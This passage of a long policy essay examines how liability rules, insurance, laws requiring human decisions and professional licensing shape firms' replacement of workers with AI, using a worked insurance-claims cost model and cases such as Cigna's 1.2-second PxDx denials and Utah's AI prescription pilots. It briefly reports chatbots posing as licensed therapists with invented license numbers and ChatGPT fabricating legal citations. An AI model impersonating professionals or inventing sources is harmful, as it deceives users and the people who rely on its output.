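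Claims will also be easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that a product was defective, or that a defect caused an injury, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

The directive helps much less with decisions about money and jobs. It protects only natural persons and doesn't cover purely financial loss, so someone whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim or whose bank wrongly refuses a loan can't claim compensation under it. A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed by the European Commission in 2022, would have helped in some of those cases. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presumed that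 the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It did so later that year, so national law still governs such claims.

The new rules give firms reasons both for and against automating. Developers will presumably charge more to cover their liability. But they now also share the cost when an AI system injures someone, and a hospital may feel safer buying a diagnostic system if its developer is strictly liable.

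### When liability favors people

If the firm pays whoever made the decision, the liability that the handover adds is

N × (e_AI × c_AI − e_person × c_person),

where N is the number of decisions a year, e is the share that go wrong and c is the average cost of an error to the firm. That average includes the many errors for which nobody sues. If one misled passenger in 20 pursued a claim like Moffatt's, each wrong answer would cost Air Canada about C$33 in damages.

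In the invented claims department from earlier, N is 100,000 and each error costs $2,000. The saving is $3.6 million, and the costs other than liability come to $1.9 million.

| AI errors a year, compared with the adjusters | Added liability | Gain from the handover |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more | $2.0m | −$0.3m |
| 500 more | $1.0m | $0.7m |
| The same | $0 | $1.7m |
| 500 fewer | −$1.0m | $2.7m |

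Liability stops the firm from handing the adjusters' work to the AI only at the highest error rate. Once the AI makes fewer errors than the adjusters, liability favors the AI, and each further improvement raises the cost of keeping people compared with using the AI.

Even if AI and people make errors at the same rate, an AI error may cost more. One of Yu and colleagues' interviewees said that a human mistake comes with explanations, such as somebody's failure to do due diligence, whereas an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain. Suppose that people and AI both get 3% of claims wrong, but that an AI error costs $2,600 to settle, $600 more than a human one, because the insurer can't tell a judge why it happened. Over 3,000 errors, the added liability is $1.8 million, which is just enough to make the insurer wait. This disadvantage could disappear too, because an AI system can keep a complete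 record of what it read and did, while an adjuster may not remember the file. Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story". Good records can help a firm, but records can also hurt it if they show that it ignored a warning.

AI errors may also come all at once, because every copy of an AI system has the same blind spots, while those of human adjusters differ. Suppose the AI normally errs as often as people do, but each year there is a 5% chance that a faulty update makes it refuse 20,000 valid claims. That adds an average of 1,000 errors a year, or $2.0 million, but the cost in a bad year is $40 million. A common cause also makes it easier for claimants to sue as a group. People can fail together too, for instance when a manager tells every adjuster to misread the same clause, so the size of AI's disadvantage depends on how much more often software fails this way. The risk of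 simultaneous errors is probably the most durable reason for liability to favor people, since a lower average error rate does not by itself prevent a rare, very large failure.

### Firms with too little to lose

All of this assumes that the firm can pay. A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award, so the prospect of damages does little to deter it. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such firms take too little care, engage too much in risky activities and have little reason to buy insurance.

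Suppose a small company offers to run the claims department and has $0.5 million left after its ordinary bills. If its AI causes $2.0 million of harm, the victims can collect at most $0.5 million and must bear the other $1.5 million themselves. With the other figures unchanged, the company faces $2.4 million in costs and saves $3.6 million, so it gains $1.2 million by automating. A well-funded insurer would lose $0.3 million.

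Correlated errors make this much worse. A contractor with $0.5 million in assets loses the same amount in a $40 million disaster as in a $0.5 million one. If the $40 million disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, the contractor's expected annual loss is $25,000, while the expected harm is $2 million. Rare, very large failures therefore hardly affect the contractor's calculation, though they ought to worry a careful insurer.

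An insurer could not escape its debts by hiring a thinly funded contractor, because it would still owe its policyholders what their policies promised. A firm is more likely to avoid liability this way when the victims have no contract with it, as when an agent damages a stranger's computer network. Lawmakers could require these contractors to hold a minimum amount of capital, like the cash that Delaware would demand from its AI companies. They could also require insurance, as most countries do of drivers, few of whom could pay for a serious injury themselves.

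### Insurance as a gate

Even firms that could survive a lawsuit often need insurance, because customers, lenders and landlords ask for proof of it. An insurer that refuses to cover AI can therefore stop a firm from handing functions to AI, even when no law forbids it.

Some insurers have begun refusing to cover harm caused by AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy, which would end coverage for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to much of the American industry, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one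 company, but not thousands of losses at once from one AI provider's mistake.

Other insurers see a market for AI cover. Munich Re has sold cover for poorly performing AI since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that covers damages and legal costs when a customer sues over an AI tool's error. It pays only when the tool performs worse than it did at the outset, for example when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The firm still bears the cost of the original 5% of errors, which it can estimate, while the insurer takes on the risk of an unexpected decline.

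The price of cover matters as much as its availability. If the insurer with a 5% chance of a $40 million failure can buy cover at one and a half times the expected loss, the premium is $3.0 million. The handover then costs $4.9 million in total, so the insurer waits. If several years of claims data persuade underwriters that the chance is really 1%, the premium falls to $0.6 million and the total to $2.5 million. The insurer then automates, even though its AI may be no better than before.

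Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability would hinder the use of AI agents if firms could neither manage the risk nor insure against it. That seems right for the next few years, at least for cautious companies. But insurers exclude AI losses because they lack data and fear correlated losses, and every firm that uses AI without cover helps to supply the data. An underwriter may at first require human review as a condition of cover, but will have little reason to keep requiring it if reviewed and unreviewed systems turn out to produce the same losses.

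### When not using AI becomes careless

Negligence law doesn't permanently favor the human way of doing things. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new devices, so common practice is not always a defense. In a later case he expressed the idea as a formula, under which a precaution is required if its burden B is less than P × L, the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of the loss.

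Suppose adjusters get 3% of claims wrong, each error causes a $2,000 loss, and an AI check that costs $4 a claim would reduce the error rate to 2%. The check would prevent an expected loss of $20 a claim (1% × $2,000). Because this is more than the check costs, an insurer that doesn't use it is negligent under Hand's formula.

A. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau made this argument about medicine in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). They expected malpractice law to require machine diagnosis once it clearly outperformed doctors, and worried that hospitals would then have little legal or financial reason to keep doctors involved. The change may come more slowly in medicine than the formula suggests, because courts usually judge doctors by what other competent doctors do. But once most doctors use AI, the same test counts against those who don't. According to CPI, the law firm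 Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz similarly warns companies already using agents that conduct which seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards become firmer.

Even where Hand's formula requires an insurer to use AI, it may also require a human adjuster if the two together make fewer errors than either does alone. But the human review must justify its cost. A sign-off that costs $5 a claim is worth paying for only if it prevents at least one $2,000 error in every 400 claims. If it prevents fewer, a court using the formula would have no reason to blame the insurer for removing the reviewer.

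## Do laws that require a human decision keep people deciding?

Laws that require a human decision apply even when a reviewer catches too few errors to justify the cost, so they give an insurer a reason to keep that reviewer that negligence law does not. Legislators have written such laws mainly for decisions that can seriously harm someone, such as refusing a loan, a job or medical treatment. The laws are fairly clear about when a person must be involved but much vaguer about what that person must do.

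### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In practice this right is a ban with three exceptions. A firm may automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

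A rule limited to "solely" automated decisions gives firms a reason to add a person who always agrees with the system. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. After a lender turned down a woman identified as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. The agency gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the weighting secret and said that its clients made the decisions.

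The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If the bank's refusal had been the only decision that counted, OQ might never have obtained an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to give her one and the bank generally wouldn't know how the score worked. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had determined the outcome in her case.

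On this reasoning, whether a decision is automated depends on how closely the outcome follows the software, and a firm can't change that by putting a person's name on the letter. But the judges were closing a gap that arose because one company ran the software and another made the decision. They didn't say how much an employee must do when one firm does both. Britain has since replaced Article 22 in its own law with *Automated individual decision-making*, a set of articles that treat a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". That test is better at catching nominal oversight, although somebody still has to decide what "meaningful" requires.

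An insurer can comply with Article 22 by employing adjusters whose judgment affects the outcome, or, far more cheaply, by fitting its decisions into an exception and offering human review on request. If the AI refuses 20,000 of 100,000 claims a year and 5% of those claimants ask for a person, 1,000 claims need review. Having adjusters process them again from scratch, at $40 each, would cost $40,000 a year, or 1% of what the insurer spent when adjusters processed every claim.

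### The AI Act's overseers

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many that firms use for hiring and credit. Article 14, reproduced with the July 2026 amendments in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to how these systems are designed. Developers must make it possible for people to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also help people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

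Firms that use these systems have their own duties under Article 26. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*) and support them in the work. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and inform the workers and applicants it affects. Most of these duties have been postponed and will apply from December 2, 2027 (National Law Review).

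Neither article requires a person to decide each case, except that two people must confirm certain biometric identifications. A bank could comply while its AI decides every loan application, as long as a trained employee watches the system and can intervene. Some firms don't do even that much. According to a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, firms tend to point to an organizational chart when they need to document their human oversight.

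Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticizes the law for placing the duty about automation bias on developers, when the bias also depends on the setting in which people use the system. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many files the person reading it must finish that day. A regulator would also probably struggle to prove that an overseer was insufficiently aware of a bias.

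### Refusing patients and dismissing workers

California has a stricter rule for health insurance. Under AGORA's text of *California SB 1120* (2024), AI and other software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician competent in the issues may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The denial must name the responsible professional and give a direct telephone number or extension. The law took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. The rule appears to leave insurers free to automate approvals, which is sensible because patients seldom need protection from them.

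American rules on automated hiring and firing require much less. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to disclose when they use AI, but it doesn't require a person to make the decision. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion in hiring. An employer can avoid the audit by concluding that its recruiters still exercise enough discretion. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found that only 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers judge for themselves whether it covers them.

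California's governor vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Colorado legislators postponed their 2024 AI act, which provided for human review of appeals where technically feasible. California's privacy agency has, however, issued rules that firms must comply with by January 1, 2027. They apply to significant decisions, including hiring and firing, when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A firm must then give notice, explain the decision on request and usually offer an opt-out or an appeal to a person.

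A firm can stay outside those rules by keeping a person involved. Under the agency's definition, that person must know how to interpret the output, must analyze it together with other relevant information, and must have authority to change the decision. This definition is more precise than anything in Article 22, but like the other rules it sets no minimum time for the review.

### What five minutes buys

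In the invented claims department, sign-off costs $5 a claim, which would pay for five minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. The table shows what other lengths of review would cost for 100,000 claims a year, assuming a full-time reviewer works 2,000 hours a year.

| Time per claim | Cost per claim | Cost per year | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes (the adjuster's whole job) | $40 | $4.0m | 33 |
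| 22 minutes | $22 | $2.2m | 18 |
| 5 minutes | $5 | $0.5m | 4 |
| 1.2 seconds | $0.02 | $2,000 | One, for less than a week |

In five minutes, someone can read a short file and notice that a photograph shows the wrong house, but they probably can't work out whether a leak was sudden or slow, which may require reading a surveyor's report and calling a plumber.

The insurer would gain $1.7 million a year from the handover if its AI made no more errors than people. It could spend that much more on review before the handover stopped saving money, which would bring total review spending to $2.2 million a year, or 22 minutes a claim. A rule that requires less review than that changes how many people the insurer employs but doesn't stop it from automating.

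Very short reviews can lead an insurer to automate when it would otherwise have waited. With 1,000 extra errors a year, the handover cost $3.9 million and saved only $3.6 million. If the insurer cuts the review to 1.2 seconds and nothing else changes, the cost falls to about $3.4 million and automation becomes profitable. In practice, some errors that reviewers used to catch would get through, but the insurer would pay only for those that claimants pursue.

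### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The figure of 1.2 seconds comes from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Internal records obtained in 2023 by ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, and The Capitol Forum showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which compared the treatment on a claim with a list of approved diagnoses. Doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

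One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the two months. At five minutes each, that would have been about five years of full-time work.

Cigna (2023) called the coverage a misrepresentation and said that PxDx covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it was neither AI nor an algorithm, and that it denied nobody care because the review came after treatment. In a longer reply, Cigna said it automatically paid 94% of the claims that went through the process and that the denials made up less than 1% of all its claims. Most patients owed nothing extra, and doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* adds that, according to the company, a physician individually reviewed mismatched claims, no more than 50 at a time.

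Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's account. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims in the process, PxDx handled five million claims in two months, which is plausible for an insurer with 18 million members. The two accounts conflict over whether the doctors reviewed anything. Cigna's reply gives no other figure for the time they took. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that these claims were not reviewed by "a doc or nurse or anything like that."

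PxDx was simple code-matching, as Cigna says, but that makes it a more worrying precedent. Many states already required a doctor to review medical denials, yet a decade-old list was enough to reduce that review to a click. A language model that writes a persuasive reason for each denial would make such a cursory review easier to defend.

The requirement for human review had also protected patients by making claims expensive to deny. A denial that went through a nurse and a medical director could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small claims. Batch signing removed that expense. When the company considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which is probably less than a full review would have cost.

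A court has since provisionally rejected Cigna's reading of its obligations. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd let part of a proposed class action proceed in March 2025. The patients' insurance plans called for a medical director to determine medical necessity, and Drozd held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with that language. He was deciding only whether the patients had stated a plausible claim, and he dismissed their claims for the denied benefits but let them amend those claims. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that they were still taking depositions in August 2026, with trial set for November 2027. Even if the patients win, the verdict will come more than four years after the first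 report.

### What happens when people review a machine's advice

More time would help only if reviewers used it to disagree when they should. Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Even doctors trained to use AI sometimes follow its wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half of them the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others.

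Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

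Hiring shows a similar pattern. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues gave 528 people simulated AI recommendations, some racially biased, and asked them to choose candidates for various jobs. Without a biased recommendation, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. A recruiter who makes the final choice may therefore reproduce the discrimination that requiring a human decision is meant to prevent.

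However, people don't always defer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect advice from an AI decision aid in 9% of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often rejected correct advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, who found that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back toward their earlier practice.

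The size of the bias evidently depends on the task, so the radiologists' figures don't necessarily apply to insurance adjusters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that it varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. But approving bad refusals and overturning good ones are mistakes that don't cancel out. A reviewer who makes both adds cost and may add no accuracy, which strengthens an employer's case for dropping the reviewer.

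### Permission for the system, blame for the reviewer

Ben Green thinks that oversight rules can do harm by legitimizing systems that officials might otherwise have rejected. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most of them require people to judge an algorithm's advice and override it at the right moments, which, according to the evidence, they cannot do. A legislator who worries about an unreliable risk score may accept it because a judge has the last word, even though the judge can't tell when the score is wrong.

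Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring government agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Private insurers don't submit their software for public approval, but a regulator could ask them for the same evidence.

His argument works well against rules that merely require somebody to be present. It is less convincing as an argument against any human-decision rule, because even a rule that people mostly evade can give victims something to enforce. Cigna's patients got into court because a plan term required a medical director to make the decision. Without that term, the speed of the denials would still have been scandalous, but it might not have been a breach.

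The reviewer may also be blamed for failures they had little control over. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this and develops it in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and suddenly returned control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes.

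A later case fits the idea closely. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone and eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver shared the blame, but Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine that rarely needed help, which people are known to be bad at.

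In an ordinary firm, the crumple zone only partly protects the employer, which still has to pay for its employees' carelessness. But the employer can shift the disgrace, the dismissal and perhaps the loss of a professional license to the reviewer. California's requirement to name the clinician behind each denial could therefore give the clinician a strong personal reason to read the file. If the employer allows no time to read it, however, the requirement could direct patients' anger at the clinician instead of the employer.

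### What makes a review real

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research showing that people also rely less on a machine's bad advice if they must reach their own decision before seeing it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar techniques on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that the techniques reduced over-reliance more than explaining the machine's advice did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so firms that choose software by how much their staff like it will tend to choose designs that do less to prevent over-reliance.

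Explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, as *Trusting the Tool* notes, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. If an AI quotes the exact clause behind a refusal, a claims adjuster can check it in a minute, whereas three fluent paragraphs about the claimant's circumstances may only make the refusal sound right. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit from explanations about fairness in simulated parole decisions.

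Reviewers also need to be able to refuse without being penalized. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared. The company denies that they had any incentive to reject claims, but a doctor who opened every file would have come last on that measure. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people made fewer automation errors when held accountable for accuracy or overall performance. An inexpensive way to create that accountability is to require reviewers to record a reason for each approval and have someone else read a sample of the reasons, though this fails if the AI writes them.

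An insurer could have reviewers decide a random 5% of claims before seeing the AI's answer. Doing this for every claim would remove the saving, but 5,000 blind reviews a year at $40 each cost $200,000. If 3% of the AI's decisions in the sample are wrong, the insurer knows the AI's true error rate to within about half a percentage point, provided that the blind reviewers are right. It can then compare that rate with how often the ordinary reviewers overturn the AI. It can also plant known errors in the ordinary reviewers' queue, as airport software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags.

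Appeals are a poorer check because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. In a letter to Cigna that ProPublica reported in 2023, a congressional committee chair noted that members of the company's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five prior authorization refusals and won about 80% of those appeals. That rate can't be applied to all refusals, but even if every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, about 16% of all refusals were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals would reveal even less about that system.

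The evidence that these measures help comes mostly from short experiments in which participants know they are being watched. It is much less certain that an adjuster will stay alert after three years of approving decisions from a system that is nearly always right. Planted errors seem the most promising remedy, though none of the laws described here requires them. They make mistakes common enough to be worth looking for, and they show the employer when a reviewer has stopped looking.

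### How managers expected to respond

A rule may slow the handover before anyone complies with it, because managers expect trouble. In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) tested this on 1,245 American managers in August 2019. They randomly assigned the managers different short texts to read and asked how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the following year. The average answer was 3.4. Some managers read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed federal law requiring firms to disclose how their AI systems work and what effects they have. These managers planned to adopt AI in 0.55 fewer processes than the control group, a reduction of 16%.

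Reminding managers that existing negligence, employment and civil rights law already applies to AI had at least as large an effect. Texts about a regulator for the manager's own industry had no significant effect overall. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that specific rules deter firms less than general ones, but the comparison isn't clean, because the text for the car industry described a regulator that wanted to remove barriers to innovation. The reduction in planned adoption came mainly from firms with revenue below $10 million.

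This is early evidence about what managers said they would do, from before generative AI and most of the laws described here. The study also tested disclosure rules and legal reminders, not a requirement for human decisions. The managers planned to move money from training and outside software into developing a strategy, and to hire more managers, without spending less on AI overall. This suggests that they were reacting partly to uncertainty. If so, the delay should shrink as courts and regulators settle what the rules require, and a firm that learns it can comply with a few seconds of review will have little reason to wait.

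## Can professional licences reserve work for people?

A professional license makes careless review riskier for the reviewer, because a doctor or lawyer who approves bad decisions can lose the right to practice, while an unlicensed employee may lose only a job. Licensing rules for a profession also apply to companies that sell AI directly to the public and employ nobody qualified to sign off on the work. Licensing often affects who gets paid as well, since health insurers tend to pay only for services from a licensed provider.

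How much work a license keeps for people depends on what it reserves. A law can reserve an act, so that only license holders may perform it, or just a title. Oregon reserved a title when it barred AI from using the title "nurse", effective January 2026. Other rules reserve a signature or a payment and leave much of the underlying work open to software.

| Work | What the rules mainly reserve | What AI can do within them |
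|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy in Illinois | The act | Scheduling, billing and record-keeping |
| Nursing in Oregon | The title, under the 2026 law | Whatever other laws on nursing allow |
| Prescribing | The authorization | Propose a prescription for a clinician to approve |
| Legal practice | Advice on a person's own case, and representation | Give general information and write drafts for a lawyer |
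| Auditing a public company | The signed opinion | Much of the testing and calculation |
| Reading scans under Medicare | Payment for the interpretation | Sort, measure and flag scans for a physician |

Most of these rules are older than the technology. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that state medical and pharmacy laws mostly assume that license-holders are human.

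### Illinois bans AI therapy

Illinois turned that assumption into an explicit ban in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and to draft treatment plans, which they must review and approve. They may not use it to hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions, even if they are willing to take responsibility. A clinic therefore can't have AI conduct the conversations that make up most of a therapist's job and pay one therapist to sign off on them all.

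Companies have left the state or changed how they describe their products. The therapy app Ash blocked Illinois users, while Earkick changed its description from "your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care", according to Newsday. The new description may keep Earkick within the law, because the act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. The Daily Herald reports that the state will enforce the ban by responding to complaints, and that it is unclear whether a disclaimer would protect a company. The company behind Ash complained to blocked users that the law leaves general chatbots free to operate (Fortune, 2025). If that is right, the ban protects therapists' jobs inside clinics but can't stop clients from talking to a chatbot instead of booking an appointment.

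Other states have nonetheless followed. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that the last five acted in 2026 and that Rhode Island's law takes effect in January 2027. Tennessee's law is closer to protecting a professional title, since it prohibits AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals.

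Existing licensing laws may also apply to AI. In 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked licensing boards in all 50 states to act against chatbot characters that posed as licensed therapists and made up license numbers. Pennsylvania has since sued over Character.AI's psychiatrist bots, as Ruttenberg (2026) discusses in *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*.

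### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Utah took the opposite approach with prescriptions. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including blood thinners and psychiatric medication but no controlled substances. A clinician must have written the original prescription.

According to Stanford's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms. The state did not license the software. Utah's legislature had already authorized such waivers for AI companies, so an executive office could grant this one without another vote.

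The state could also do this without involving the doctors who oversee the profession. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only once the system was live. In April the board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that every refill requires a clinical reassessment. The state refused, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, but later formed a joint working group with the board.

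Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that a physician was still approving every renewal seven months into the pilot. During the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When that physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

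The higher figure somewhat overstates the system's performance. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first hesitated, so the second opinion could raise the approval rate but never lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, records no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits.

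In October another company, Nolla Health, began a Utah pilot in which AI issues *initial* prescriptions for acne creams. Two physicians approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Later the AI will prescribe directly, and doctors will eventually review a 10% sample each month, plus any case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor. To reach each new stage, the system needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state. Agreement on Doctronic's renewals was 91% by one count and 97% by another, so whether a system meets the 95% threshold can depend on how the regulator counts agreement.

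Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, said in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that Nolla's system may count as a medical device that needs federal permission, and that federal law may limit prescribing to licensed humans. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is taking a hands-off approach for now.

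The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state has authorized it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized the technology. States could therefore still reserve prescribing for people. The bill's prospects look poor. According to LegisLetter's *H.R. 238*, the bill had no cosponsors in April 2026 and had not moved since its referral to a House committee in January 2025. In June its sponsor, David Schweikert, proposed a narrower change, an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026) that would allow AI prescribing in military health care under similar conditions.

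### Lawyers and auditors

Two sets of rules protect American lawyers. Unauthorized-practice rules bar anyone else from representing a person in court or advising on that person's case, although states disagree about where general information ends and advice begins. Lawyers must also sign what they file. They may use AI to write an entire brief, but they are responsible for its contents. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

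Most states also forbid people who aren't lawyers from owning a law firm or sharing its fees, so a software company can't buy a firm there, automate the work and keep the savings. Arizona abolished this restriction in January 2021. A few months earlier, Utah had opened a supervised trial that allowed outside owners and, in some cases, providers who weren't lawyers. Stanford researchers found that by 2025 the number of approved firms had risen from 19 in 2022 to 136 in Arizona, and had fallen from a peak of 39 to 11 in Utah. Utah's Supreme Court had meanwhile tightened the trial's entry rules.

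Arizona's change affects who profits from automation more than who may practice law. The AI company Eudia opened an Arizona law firm in September 2025, but licensed people must still do or supervise the firm's legal work. In May 2025, England's solicitors' regulator approved a similar arrangement for Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover small debts. Named solicitors remain responsible, and the founders planned to check every document at first and only samples later.

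Requiring a signature can protect very little work, as auditing shows. A company with publicly traded shares in the United States must have a registered accounting firm audit its accounts. The firm signs the opinion, and since 2017 it has had to disclose the name of the partner in charge. The rules require supervision of the work but don't require a person to check each invoice. If AI tests every payment in a ledger, where junior accountants used to test a few hundred, the firm can sign the same opinion with a smaller staff.

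Investors can also share in the savings despite limits on who may own an audit firm. They split the business in two. Accountants own the part that signs audits, and the investors own a company that supplies it with staff and technology and sells other services. EisnerAmper did this in 2021 and Grant Thornton's American firm did it in 2024.

### Why radiologists still have jobs

Radiology is the best-known example of a profession that AI was expected to eliminate. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. By July 2025 the FDA had listed about 1,250 medical devices that use AI, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology.

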